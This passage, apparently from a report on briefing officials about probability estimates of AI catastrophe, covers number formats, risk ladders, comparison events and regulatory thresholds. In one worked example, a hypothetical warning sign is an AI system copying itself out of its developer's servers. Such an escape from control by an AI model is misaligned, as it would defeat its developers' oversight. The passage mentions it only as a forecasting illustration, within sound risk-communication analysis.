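The detector is still useful, because a flag raises the chance that a run was dangerous from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12. That second figure, about 8%, depends on how common dangerous runs are. If 100 of the 10,000 runs were dangerous, the same detector would flag 90 of them and 99 of the others, so nearly half of all flags would be real. A regulator comparing two developers' detectors therefore needs to know how common dangerous behaviour was in each set of tests. Natural frequencies have to include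 this information, which is missing when only the detectors' percentages are reported.

The example works because someone can count actual runs. The counts may still mislead if the test runs differ from how people use the model after release, but that is an ordinary sampling problem, and a regulator can ask for a better sample.

### A probability with no population

The detector example worked because it had a reference class and gave the listener something to calculate. "A 10% chance of extinction" has no reference class, and the briefing contains no test result to combine with that probability. Rephrasing it as "AI kills everyone in 10 worlds out of 100" only restates the forecaster's degree of belief.

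Papers define "natural frequency" differently. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (2026) gives "10 out of 100" as an example. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) use the term only for a set of counts from one pool of people, used to revise a probability. They call "10 in 100" on its own a rate. By their definition, the Cochrane result is about natural frequencies and does not support changing "10%" to "10 in 100". On that narrower question, *Evidence-based risk communication* (2014), a systematic review of 91 studies, found the comparison between frequencies and percentages inconclusive.

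There is still a reasonable case for talking about imaginary worlds, and it is strongest when the briefing does include evidence that could change the estimate. Take a forecaster who gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance, and suppose that officials want to know how much a particular warning sign should worry them, such as an AI system copying itself out of its developer's servers. The forecaster pictures 1,000 equally plausible futures, of which 100 end in catastrophe. The warning sign appears in 80 of those 100 and in 270 of the other 900. If it happens, the estimate should rise to

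80 / (80 + 270) ≈ 23%.

If the deadline passes without it, 20 catastrophic futures remain among 650, and the estimate should fall to about 3%. These numbers are invented, and in a real briefing they would be the forecaster's judgements. But the arithmetic is as easy for imaginary futures as for real patients, and a minister learns from the result what to watch for and how much the forecaster would change the estimate. The study of intelligence analysts offers some support, since analysts also have to revise their beliefs about events that happen once. It found more coherent estimates, but more coherent estimates are not necessarily more accurate.

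A second argument is that a percentage can leave unclear what it is a percentage of. *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* (Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a woman whose doctor tells her that an antidepressant carries a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. She may think this means problems in 30% of her own sexual encounters, when the doctor meant 30% of patients. A listener could similarly take "a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe" to mean that a tenth of people will die. The mistake would be easy to make in a briefing on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, because the panel estimated a 0.3% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity. Saying "In 3 of 1,000 possible futures, AI kills more than a tenth of humanity" separates the probability from the death toll.

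The wording can also include the chance that the catastrophe does not happen. Ancker and colleagues found eight usable experiments that described a bad event either as the chance that it happens or as the chance that it does not. In four of them, the event seemed more likely when the wording gave the chance that it happens. In the other four, the wording made no difference. "AI kills everyone in 10 of these futures and not in the other 90" gives the listener both chances.

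The main danger is that an official will remember "10 worlds in 100" as the result of a study. It helps to word the estimate as one person's judgment: "Of 100 futures that seem equally plausible to this forecaster today, AI kills everyone in 10." If the briefing contains no evidence for revising the estimate and readers are unlikely to misunderstand which event it refers to, a plain percentage works better because it is shorter and looks less like a count.

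### The 1-in-X effect

The paper by Ancker and colleagues is part of Making Numbers Meaningful, a large review of experiments on presenting health numbers to patients and other lay people. The reviewers searched the literature up to 2020. Their paper covers 161 articles on single probabilities, which report 466 findings about how likely or worrying an event seemed, what people intended to do, how much they trusted the information and which formats they liked. The evidence covers number formats, comparison events, anecdotes, time periods and verbal probabilities.

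A panel of experts scored the credibility of each finding from 1 to 10, considering the sample, statistics, effect size, quality of the measures and risk of bias. The reviewers then grouped findings on the same question and graded each group. A "strong" grade requires at least two findings that agree, at least one of them highly credible. "Moderate" and "weak" allow for less credible or less consistent findings, and "insufficient" means that there were too few findings or that they conflicted. The grades reflect confidence in a conclusion rather than the size of an effect, so a "strong" grade can apply to the conclusion that a format makes no difference.

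The reviewers give a strong grade to the conclusion that people perceive a probability as higher when it is written as "1 in X" than as a percentage or a rate such as "5 in 100". Of 22 findings, 16 showed this effect, though two of them only at some probability levels and in some emotional conditions. The other six found no effect. Under the review's own rules, a mix of positive and null findings is only moderately consistent and would normally earn a moderate grade, so "strong" looks a little generous, although no finding showed the opposite effect.

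Three findings concerned what people intended to do. In two, both of high credibility, the 1-in-X format influenced intentions more than other formats did, and in the third it made no difference. The review has no findings on whether number formats affect people's ability to tell one probability from another. A minister who hears "1 in 10" may feel more alarmed than one who hears "10%", but these experiments do not show whether either would respond differently to 1%.

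Bonner and colleagues describe the effect as small but consistent, and no more common among people who are bad with numbers. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021), however, reports a larger effect. The same risk seemed 11 points higher as "x in 100" than as a percentage, 13 points higher as "x in 1,000" and 30 points higher as "1 in x". The lowest risk in that experiment was 0.1%, and there was slight evidence that the gap narrows as risks get smaller.

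The COVID-19 result also conflicts with Making Numbers Meaningful, which concludes that percentages and rates such as "10 in 100" produce the same perceived likelihood. Five of the review's six findings showed no difference. The sixth compared rates in running text with percentages in a table, so the layout may explain the difference it found. Bonner and colleagues take a middle position, citing some evidence that risks seem higher as frequencies than as percentages, especially to less numerate people and possibly when the percentages are small. A briefer can reasonably treat "10%" and "10 in 100" as nearly equivalent and "1 in 10" as the format most likely to raise the perceived risk.

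The tendency of "1 in X" to make risks feel larger could explain why the public's estimates of extinction from AI were lower on the tournament's 1-in-X form, where people had to choose a number rather than read one. If 1 in 1,000 feels likelier than 0.1%, a person who wants to express a mild worry has to choose a smaller probability on the 1-in-X form than on the percentage form. However, an effect of the size found in the reading experiments can hardly account for a drop by a factor of 600,000.

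It is uncertain whether the effect carries over to AI catastrophe. All the experiments in the review used health risks, most of which affect some people and not others. If "1 in 20" feels likely because readers imagine themselves as the one patient in twenty who is harmed, the effect may be weaker for extinction, which would kill everyone. A briefer who wants to avoid exaggeration loses little by assuming that the effect does carry over.

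### Denominators and frightening images

Another bias, *denominator neglect*, is the tendency to pay attention to how many people an event affects and too little to how many there are altogether. *How to make a risk seem riskier* describes the best-known demonstration, an experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi. Participants saw death rates for familiar causes, sometimes per 100 people and sometimes per 10,000, and rated how risky each cause was. They consistently gave higher ratings when the denominator was larger. They even rated cancer as riskier when it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice the first.

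If the same happened with AI estimates, a briefer could make the expert panel's 0.3% sound worse by writing it as 3,000 in a million. But Ancker and colleagues identified nine usable findings on denominators, including two from Yamagishi, and judged them too inconsistent to support any conclusion. Five of the others compared rates with different denominators, and only one showed a difference in perceived likelihood. In another experiment, using grids of small figures, a larger denominator increased worry about two rare side effects but not about two common ones. A further study found no effect, though its small sample may have missed one. Yamagishi's result shows that denominators can mislead people badly, but it is unclear whether they usually do.

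Denominator neglect can't explain the 1-in-X effect either. Someone who looked only at the top number would find "5 in 100" more alarming than "1 in 20", but people tend to find "1 in 20" more alarming.

Another explanation for the effect of frequencies is that they bring people to mind. *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000) surveyed all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law by post, and 409 replied. The clinicians judged how likely psychiatric patients were to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. They perceived a much higher risk when given a relative frequency than when given a comparable probability. *Communicating violence risk* (Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues, 2002) reports that clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital after reading "20 out of 100 patients" than after reading "20%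 likely".

Slovic and colleagues attribute this to the more frightening images that frequencies evoke. "20% likely" describes one patient who may well be harmless, while "20 out of 100 patients" leads readers to picture twenty people committing violence. The contrast between reading a number and choosing one also appears within this survey. Clinicians estimating a likelihood themselves gave lower figures on frequency scales than on probability scales, but at any given figure they considered the patient more dangerous if the figure came from a frequency scale.

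Only 28% of the clinicians replied, so those who did may not be typical. Monahan and colleagues ran a follow-up study with 226 clinical psychologists who had a professional interest in forensic work. They reasoned that if frequencies worked by evoking images, a vivid description of the violence should have the same effect. Both led to more cautious decisions, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities.

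These clinicians were reading about the kind of case they handle at work, so expertise doesn't guarantee protection against format effects. Their results need not contradict the finding in Making Numbers Meaningful that rates and percentages feel the same, because that review covers patients and lay people reading about health. The effect was limited to forensic staff, which suggests that the audience's experience matters. Officials who investigate cyberattacks or run emergency services may have more disturbing images in mind than finance officials do, and could respond more strongly to "10 in 100". It is harder to guess what people picture when they hear about 10 worlds out of 100. They could find ten dead planets more frightening than twenty violent patients, or too strange to feel anything about.

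Making Numbers Meaningful found that grids showing everyone, with the affected people in colour, made a probability seem smaller than the number alone did, while pictures of only the affected people made it seem larger. The invented theatre briefing, where a drawing of the full audience made the risk feel larger, would be an exception to this pattern. The review also found moderate evidence that adding a full grid to a "1 in X" figure makes the likelihood seem lower, closer to how it seems with an ordinary rate. A briefer who has to repeat somebody's "1 in 10" could add such a grid to offset the format's effect.

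### Formats for 10%, 0.4% and one in a million

Bonner and colleagues advise against using "1 in X" in decision aids for patients because it can bias readers and makes risks awkward to compare, since a larger X means a smaller risk. They want decision aids to inform patients without steering them, and a briefing for a minister should meet the same standard. An advocate who chooses "1 in 10" because it feels more alarming is trying to persuade, and the minister is entitled to the neutral version as well.

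Estimates of AI catastrophe differ so much in size that one format will not suit all of them:

| Estimate | On its own | Beside an estimate of a different size | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 100 in 1,000, beside 4 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.4% | 4 in 1,000 (0.4%) | 4 in 1,000, beside 100 in 1,000 | 1 in 250 |
| One in a million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000, beside 4,000 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

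For an estimate of 10%, a percentage is short and familiar, and it doesn't suggest that the figure came from counting past cases. If the forecaster used another format, as Turner did with "one in three", the briefer should quote it and add the percentage.

Estimates near 0.4% include the 2022 superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 and AIRO's 0.47% for a catastrophe by the end of 2030. Bonner and colleagues report some evidence that people find percentages below 1% harder to understand than simple frequencies, although the difficulty may be in converting decimals rather than understanding the risk. "4 in 1,000" avoids the decimal point without using the 1-in-X format. Adding the percentage in brackets lets officials match the figure to its source, but it probably won't help them understand it, since Bonner and colleagues find no advantage in combining the two formats.

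It is sensible to round estimates this small. In a single experiment that Ancker and colleagues rate highly, extra decimal places made a probability seem larger. In the same researchers' data, people most trusted percentages with one decimal place or none. AIRO's 0.47% can become "about 5 in 1,000", which also better reflects how precisely anyone knows the figure.

The advice on formats conflicts when a briefing compares 10% with 0.4%. Bonner and colleagues say that percentages are easier to compare than frequencies because each is a single number, but 0.4% is below 1% and needs a decimal. Writing the estimates as 100 in 1,000 and 4 in 1,000 avoids the decimal and keeps the denominator constant, which they recommend whenever frequencies appear together. They also advise doing the arithmetic for the reader, so the briefer should add that the first estimate is 25 times the second. With "1 in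 10" and "1 in 250", the reader would have to work that out from two different denominators.

A briefer faces a similar choice when comparing an estimate with and without a safety measure. The Delphi experts' drop from 21.5% to 12% could be described as a cut of 44% or 9.5 percentage points. In the studies Cochrane pooled, people understood relative and absolute reductions about equally well, but they perceived the relative version as larger (a standardised difference of 0.41) and found it more persuasive (0.66). Giving both probabilities, "from 21.5% to 12%", lets an official work out either reduction and avoids the ambiguity in Gowers's "0.1% cut".

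In 2022, the median superforecaster estimated a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from AI by 2030. The 1-in-X format is hard to avoid for this estimate, because writing it as a frequency also gives "1 in 1,000,000". The percentage, 0.0001%, has so many zeros that a listener could easily miss one and be wrong by a factor of ten. The COVID-19 data suggest that 1-in-X may inflate the perceived size of small risks less than that of large ones, but the lowest risk in that experiment was a thousand times higher than one in a million.

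A common denominator also works less well at this scale. For comparison with one in a million, 0.4% has to be written as 4,000 in a million and 10% as 100,000 in a million. Bonner and colleagues report that people understand and remember a denominator of 100 better than one of 10,000, and a million is larger still. The ratio between the estimates is more useful. An estimate of 0.4% is 4,000 times an estimate of one in a million. From this an official can see how far apart two forecasters are, but not how small one in a million is.

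## Setting the probability beside everyday risks

Briefers usually try to convey how small a one-in-a-million chance is by naming a familiar event that is about as rare. A single comparison seldom changes how likely a risk seems. Showing several on a scale can help people respond differently to large and small risks. But people also respond to how high an estimate is on the scale, which depends on the range the designer chose.

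### Why small probabilities are hard to judge

In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) tested whether laypeople could tell which chemical plants were safer. They gave people the probability of a serious accident at a plant, along with comparisons to other risks, such as death in a car accident. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge differences between low probabilities. In particular, people need comparison scenarios at known points on the probability scale, so that they can draw on their own feelings about risk.

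One comparison may not be enough to show how large a risk is. Suppose a resident's chance of dying in an accident is 1 in 100,000 a year near plant A and 1 in 10 million near plant B. People who read about only one of the plants will probably picture the same toxic cloud and note that it is very unlikely, so they may well rate the two alike, although A is a hundred times as dangerous. A comparison with driving doesn't help people tell the plants apart. Driving kills about 170 people per million a year, according to a ladder in Baker's *How Location and an Action Standard on a Risk Ladder* (1995), so both plants look very safe beside it. Lightning is a more useful comparison. *Appendix B Tables List*, a set of US death rates adapted from a 1982 book, gives it 0.5 deaths per million a year, which makes plant A 20 times as deadly as lightning and plant B a fifth as deadly.

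Kunreuther and his co-authors explain their results with *evaluability*, a concept from the psychologist Christopher Hsee and colleagues. A number has low evaluability when people have nothing to judge it against. *“R” you getting this?*, a paper on the reproduction numbers of infectious diseases, describes how to use the theory in practice, by adding words, numbers or pictures that put an unfamiliar statistic in context so people can decide whether it is good or bad and whether to act. A reproduction number of 1.3 means little to someone who doesn't know that an outbreak grows when the number is above 1. People can also understand a number but still be unable to evaluate it. They may know that 1 in 100,000 is larger than 1 in 10 million and still have no idea whether either is worth worrying about.

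People may also treat both numbers as zero. *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012) cites laboratory experiments on insurance and warranties in which many people offered nothing for cover, apparently because a loss seemed too unlikely to matter. Before the 1984 chemical accident at Bhopal, firms in the industry also considered such an event so improbable that they ignored it. An official could take both AIRO's 0.01% estimate for an AI catastrophe within a year and the 2022 superforecasters' 0.0001% estimate for extinction by 2030 to mean "practically never".

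### Average ratings and sensitivity

Making Numbers Meaningful, the review of health experiments, reaches two conclusions that seem to conflict. Ancker and colleagues find moderate evidence that adding comparison events to a probability does not change how likely the event seems, but strong evidence that a risk seems more likely when shown on a logarithmic line with comparison events than when given only as "1 in X".

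The first conclusion comes from six findings, but only two of the studies cleanly compared a message with comparison events to one without. In one, breast cancer seemed equally likely whether or not readers also saw the chances of other cancers. In the other, people who saw no comparison events worried more about a treatment's side effects if they had read about its benefits first. Adding comparison events removed this irrelevant influence on worry but did not change perceived likelihood. The remaining findings come from experiments on logarithmic lines. One of these experiments compared two ways of showing the comparison events, and another changed the events and the graphic together.

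The second conclusion is based on five findings and has a similar weakness. Every logarithmic line in those studies also showed comparison events or the general population's risk, so the reviewers can't tell whether the line or the extra numbers raised the ratings.

Both conclusions are about average ratings, not how sensitive ratings are to the size of the risk. If comparison events make a large risk seem larger and a small risk seem smaller, the average may not change. This happened in an experiment that the US Environmental Protection Agency sponsored in June 1993. The researchers mailed homeowners in North and South Carolina invented news stories about radiation in homes, and 1,402 replied. In one story, residents had a lifetime lung-cancer risk of 40 in 1,000 from radon. In another, they had a risk of 1 in 100,000 from naturally radioactive sand in the foundations. A third story had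 the same small risk, but the sand came from a nuclear-waste site and readers had reason to distrust the officials.

Some homeowners received only the number. Others also received a chart with a ladder of radiation levels, multiples of the normal outdoor level, the level at which the agency recommends action, and the risks of dying from stroke, diabetes and bowel cancer. Everyone then answered four questions about how threatening the radiation seemed, which gave a total score between 4 and 23.

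| | Stated risk | Number only | Number and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Radon** | 40 in 1,000 | 13.9 | 15.8 |
| **Natural sand** | 1 in 100,000 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| **Average of these two** | | 11.8 | 11.7 |
| **Gap between these two** | | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| **Nuclear waste** | 1 in 100,000 | 12.6 | 10.4 |

The chart doubled the gap between the ratings for radon and natural sand but left their average almost unchanged, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have concluded that the chart did nothing. The chart also helped people who read about nuclear waste. Without it, their ratings were only 1.3 points below the radon group's, a difference that could have been due to chance, even though the radon risk was 4,000 times higher.

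It is unclear which part of the chart worked. Another group received no probability and learned only that the radiation was 20 times the normal outdoor level (for radon) or 1/200 of it (for nuclear waste). Their ratings, 16.5 and 10.9, were about as far apart as those of people who saw the chart, so the risks of stroke and diabetes may have added little. In earlier tests from the same research programme, comparisons with other risks made explanations seem clearer but did not significantly change how threatened people felt. This is discouraging for people briefing decision-makers on AI, because AI catastrophe has no normal background level to use instead.

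Few other studies directly test whether people respond differently to different probabilities. Only 14 of the more than 460 findings in Making Numbers Meaningful concern this ability, called *discrimination*, and two of those deal with comparison events. In one, a familiar comparison improved discrimination among people who were bad with numbers but not among the rest. In the other, a survey about how much people would pay to avoid a risk, two types of ladder made no difference, but a large grid of icons helped. Ancker and colleagues judge this evidence insufficient.

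They have slightly more confidence in labels such as "low" and "moderate", which helped people distinguish probabilities in one highly credible study. A label would help a minister less with AI, because part of what the minister has to decide is whether a 0.3% chance of a tenth of humanity dying is "low".

### How a logarithmic ladder works

In the 2022 tournament, specialists estimated a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters estimated 0.38%. The public, on the second form, estimated 1 in 30 million. On an ordinary scale one metre tall, running from 0 to 100%, the first estimate would be 3 centimetres from the bottom, the second just under 4 millimetres, and the third 33 billionths of a metre, which is too small to see.

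A logarithmic ladder solves this by making each step up multiply the probability by ten. The height of a probability *p*, as a fraction of the ladder, is

height = (log *p* − log *bottom*) / (log *top* − log *bottom*),

where *bottom* and *top* are the probabilities at the two ends. A ladder from 1 in 100 million to certainty has eight steps. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 5.6 steps up, or 70% of the way:

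| Height | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | A fair coin lands tails | 1 in 2 |
| **81%** | **Extinction from AI by 2100, specialists** | **3%** |
| 71% | Death from a fall | 0.47% |
| **70%** | **Extinction from AI by 2100, superforecasters** | **0.38%** |
| 58% | Death by electrocution | 0.04% |
| 32% | Death by lightning | 1 in 300,000 |
| 13% | A random newborn becomes US president | 1 in 10 million |
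| **7%** | **Extinction from AI by 2100, public (second form)** | **1 in 30 million** |

The figures for falls and electrocution are the annual rates in *Appendix B Tables List* (60 and 5.3 deaths per million) multiplied by the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. The coin, lightning and newborn comparisons come from the tournament's list, which the public saw before answering.

The ladder makes all three estimates visible, but readers may assume that equal steps on it represent equal differences in probability. The superforecasters' estimate is 11% of the ladder's length below the specialists' and 63% of its length above the public's, so their disagreement with the public looks more than five times as large as their disagreement with the specialists. In percentage points, it is smaller, at 0.38 compared with 2.62. With 8.2 billion people alive, those gaps amount to about 31 million and 215 million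 expected deaths.

A logarithmic ladder shows how many times likelier one forecaster thinks extinction is than another does, but it is a poor guide to the value of a safety measure. The Delphi experts' drop from 21.5% to 12% would cover only 3% of this ladder's height, while a cut from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 would cover a full step, or 12.5%. Yet the first reduction is over a thousand times larger in percentage points. A briefer who uses a logarithmic ladder to show an official a measure's effect should print the change in percentage points next to it.

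### How height changes the reaction

*High Risk or Low* (Sandman, Weinstein and Miller, 1994) reports two experiments in which New Jersey homeowners imagined a particular level of radon or asbestos in their homes. The researchers redesigned the risk ladder so that the same level appeared either a quarter or three quarters of the way up. In both experiments, people felt more threatened when their level was higher on the page, but position significantly affected their intention to fix the problem in only one. Writing the same asbestos level as 450 fibres per cubic foot instead of 15 per litre had no effect, so people were not simply reacting to anything that looked large.

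Baker repeated the test using an invented contaminant, "fibronite", with 78 US Air Force employees who were taking professional courses. Again, those who saw their level three quarters of the way up the ladder perceived more risk. The participants were officers, enlisted staff and civilians who typically had at least a four-year degree and over ten years' experience in their field, so they resemble government officials more than most samples do. But only 13 people saw each version of the ladder, and the sample was not random.

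A briefer can produce the same shift with AI estimates by changing the range. The table shows how far up each estimate appears on three logarithmic ladders:

| Range of the ladder | 3% | 0.38% | 1 in 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million to certainty | 81% | 70% | 7% |
| 1 in a trillion to certainty | 87% | 80% | 38% |
| 1 in 1,000 to certainty | 49% | 19% | Off the bottom |

Extending the ladder down to 1 in a trillion moves the public's estimate from near the bottom to more than a third of the way up. Cutting it off at 1 in 1,000 moves the superforecasters' estimate from 70% of the way up to 19%, a slightly larger move than the one Sandman and his co-authors tested. Everything on each ladder is true, but the range changes where an estimate appears and which comparison events fit. The shortest ladder leaves out lightning and electrocution, so the superforecasters' 0.38% appears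 near the bottom, just below death from a fall, and no longer looks likelier than several familiar ways to die.

Nobody yet knows how much of this effect would carry over to officials. The homeowners and Air Force staff each looked for a single level that applied to them personally, whereas an official would see several forecasters' estimates of the same event and might pay more attention to the gaps between them. Until someone tests this, a briefer should fix the range before plotting the estimates and use the same one in every briefing, so that a new chart does not make a forecast seem to rise or fall. The briefer could also show a colleague the ladder drawn with two different ranges, and should probably leave it out if the colleague's reaction changes.

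A risk ladder can raise or lower perceived risk. Logarithmic lines raised it in the studies that Ancker and colleagues reviewed, but in a later experiment at the Air Force Institute of Technology, people who saw a ladder perceived less risk than those who did not. The 1993 chart raised perceived risk when it placed the reader's level near the top and lowered it when it placed that level near the bottom.

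### Readers who are good or bad with numbers

*Numeracy* is skill with numbers, including probabilities. In *Effect of Risk Ladder Format on Risk Perception*, Keller, Siegrist and Visschers (2009) showed a random sample of 257 people a radon risk ladder with or without the equivalent risk from smoking. Each person saw a high, medium or low risk, so the researchers could check whether ratings changed with the number. Ancker and colleagues appear to be describing this study when they report that comparison events helped only less numerate people tell risk levels apart. In *Using a Familiar Risk Comparison Within a Risk Ladder*, Keller (2011) similarly concludes from earlier experiments that more and less numerate people both understand a familiar comparison, and that it especially helps the less numerate evaluate a risk.

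A different graphic, the Paling Perspective Scale, had the opposite result. The scale is a horizontal logarithmic line with other probabilities marked on it. Keller and Siegrist (2009), in *Effect of Risk Communication Formats on Risk Perception Depending on Numeracy*, gave 266 women results of prenatal tests and colon-cancer screening that showed a high or a low risk as a ratio, a grid of icons or a Paling scale. According to Ancker and colleagues, the scale improved discrimination between high and low risks only among the more numerate women.

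The two results may be compatible. A number of cigarettes is familiar and needs no arithmetic, but a logarithmic line helps only readers who notice that each step multiplies the risk by ten. The line also showed the risk in the general population, so the graphic may not fully explain the difference. If it does, a ladder of AI estimates would work best for officials already comfortable with powers of ten, and the rest would do better with a sentence such as "about the lifetime risk of dying from a fall".

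Readers may also overlook the comparison events. Hess, Visschers and colleagues (2011), in *How do people perceive graphical risk communication?*, tracked the eye movements of 47 people looking at a risk graph and found that they concentrated on the main risk and paid less attention to the others. People who considered themselves bad with numbers had more difficulty understanding the graph. Adding more comparison events is therefore unlikely to help much, and two or three with probabilities close to the estimate are probably enough.

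IMI PROTECT's *An example of risk ladder* notes that smokers and non-smokers may interpret a risk expressed in cigarettes differently. On an asbestos ladder that Baker reproduces, half a cigarette a day corresponds to 1.5 extra cancer deaths per 1,000 people, and two and a half cigarettes appear near 6 per 1,000. The superforecasters' 0.38%, or 3.8 per 1,000, would fall between them. An official who smokes twenty a day might find that comparison reassuring, while one who has never smoked might find it alarming.

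### Choosing comparison events

The comparison event and the estimate should cover the same period. Another ladder in Baker's thesis gives annual deaths per million people, with 5,000 for smoking a pack of cigarettes a day, or 0.5% a year. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI covers 78 years. Spread evenly, it comes to about 0.005% a year, a hundredth of the smoking risk. If a briefer gave the two percentages without their periods, extinction from AI would look almost as likely as death from heavy smoking. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a primer for people who write decision aids for patients, recommends stating a time interval with the number, as in "every year 10 in 100 people". A briefer should do this for both sides of a comparison.

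The comparison event also needs an up-to-date probability. At the older rate of 0.5 deaths per million a year, the chance of death by lightning over 78 years is about 1 in 26,000. The lifetime risk on the tournament's list was 1 in 300,000, less than a tenth of that. A fall in lightning deaths since 1982 probably explains part of the difference. The ranking of familiar dangers can also change. In the old table, lightning kills more people than venomous bites and stings, but in the figures Karger gave Rodriguez, a bee or wasp sting is six times as likely to kill an American as lightning. The figures for falls and electrocution on the AI ladder are just as old, so a briefer should replace them before using the ladder.

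A comparison event should not replace the number. In one study in Making Numbers Meaningful, people preferred a plain probability to the phrase "as likely as being struck by lightning". The phrase also leaves a listener to guess how likely being struck is.

Some briefers turn a small annual probability into a waiting time, as in a "once-in-a-century flood". Ancker and colleagues report one experiment in which adding "1 case every 3,500 years" to a 1-in-X figure made people feel less threatened and less inclined to act. Adding a shorter interval had no effect. Converted this way, AIRO's 0.01% probability of a catastrophe within twelve months becomes "once in 10,000 years". This is worse than comparing the risk with an ordinary event because it suggests that the risk stays the same for thousands of years, when a one-year forecast does not cover AI systems that do not exist yet.

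The table of death rates comes with a warning that using it to compare risks can damage the speaker's credibility. Even listeners who understand the size of the risk may suspect that the speaker wants them to accept it because they already accept a larger one.

### Estimates above 1%

Few familiar causes of death have a lifetime probability above 1%. At 170 deaths per million a year, the risk of dying from driving is about 1.3% over 78 years, and the risk of dying from a fall is less than half of that. The main causes with a higher lifetime probability are illnesses such as heart disease and cancer, which mostly kill people in old age, and many listeners would not think of them as unlikely events.

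Annual rates for dangerous activities can also serve as comparisons. Hubinger's estimate of "over 10%" within ten years is roughly 1% a year if the risk is constant, which is twice the rate for smoking a pack a day on Baker's ladder and five times the rate for riding a motorcycle. But these risks differ from AI catastrophe in other ways. Smokers and motorcyclists choose their risk, smoking usually kills after decades, and neither activity kills everyone at once.

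Games of chance avoid those differences and can illustrate probabilities of any size. Five heads in a row has a probability of 1 in 32, or 3.1%, which is close to the specialists' estimate. Eight heads in a row (1 in 256, or 0.39%) is close to the superforecasters' estimate, and twenty-five in a row (1 in 34 million) is close to the public's. A briefer could demonstrate the first two with a real coin, but people may have poor intuitions about long runs.

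Listeners may not need a comparison event to tell apart estimates above 1%. In the 1993 experiment, people who received only a number felt significantly more threatened by a radon risk of 400 in 1,000 than by one of 40 in 1,000 (average scores of 16.2 and 13.9), and they were also more willing to act on the higher risk. For nuclear waste, a tenfold difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million had no significant effect on either measure. If AI estimates work the same way, officials should be able to respond differently to 4% and 40% without a comparison, though this was a single experiment on a personal health risk.

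The chart also had a drawback at these levels. When people with a 4% risk saw it four fifths of the way up a ladder, their average score rose to 15.8, almost as high as the average for people with a 40% risk who saw no chart. A briefer who puts Hubinger's 10% near the top of a ladder could cause a similar jump. It is safer to state an estimate of this size as a percentage and draw a ladder only when the briefing also includes estimates well below 1%.

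## Comparing AI with risks that regulators accept

A risk ladder can show that one event is more likely than another, but not whether either is too likely to accept. Regulators of reactors and aircraft have had to decide this for their own industries, and several publish a limit on how probable an accident should be. Comparing an AI estimate with such a limit appeals to people who decide what to permit. But the comparison can easily mislead them, because the limit and the estimate usually cover different events and periods.

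### Russell's argument

The best-known example comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Whitworth quotes it in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, an interview from December 2025. Russell reasons that if one in ten million per year is an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Shortly before the quotation, the article lists company heads' estimates of the risk, which range from 10% to 25%.

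The argument has four premises:

1. Regulators accept a meltdown with a probability of one in ten million a year.
2. The limit for extinction should be 10 to 100 times lower.
3. The company heads' estimates are roughly right.
4. Governments should not allow a technology whose risk exceeds the limit.

Only the first claim is a fact about regulation, which anyone can check against published standards. The second is a value judgement, the third relies on opinions about a single event, and the fourth applies a rule for reactors to a technology that governments have not regulated that way.

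Russell has used other numbers elsewhere. In *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Diary Of CEO, he puts the accepted risk of a meltdown at one in a million a year and says some plants achieve one in ten million. One in a trillion comes up as a limit for extinction before he settles on one in 100 million. He takes into account the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, which he puts at between one in 500 million and one in a billion a year. His limit would therefore let AI add at least five times the asteroid risk. The New World's *Germansplaining* reports a talk in Munich with the same two limits and an estimate of one in ten for AI.

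| Reported by | Meltdown limit, per year | Extinction limit, per year | AI estimate | Ratio as stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitworth | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 10–25% | 100,000 to a million |
| The Diary Of A CEO | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 25% | "Multiple millions" |
| The New World | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 10% | 10 million |

In an interview with Handelsblatt (2026), Russell said that the acceptable level of extinction risk would presumably be zero. Any risk would exceed that limit, so no ratio to it is possible. The interviewer objected that countries accept some risk from weapons that could destroy whole nations, and Russell conceded the point.

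### What nuclear and aviation standards require

Published nuclear standards are much looser than the one in ten million that Russell gave Whitworth. A policy paper by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the US goal for reactor core damage as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The Electric Power Research Institute gives the corresponding objective for a large early release of radioactive material as 1 in 100,000 a year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives British and aviation standards.

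| Standard | Event | Probability | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear goal | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Reactor-year |
| US nuclear objective | Large early release | 1 in 100,000 | Year, for one plant |
| UK nuclear, "unacceptable" above | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Plant-year |
| UK nuclear, "broadly acceptable" below | Death of a member of the public | 1 in a million | Plant-year |
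| US aviation | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion | Flight-hour |

Russell's two meltdown figures are 1,000 and 100 times stricter than the American goal. US regulators have considered one in a million, but as a guideline for a large release of radioactive material rather than for a meltdown. According to NRC (1998), the commission's policy statement on safety goals proposed studying it further. The staff gave up on it in 1993 because it would have been stricter than the safety goals it was meant to support.

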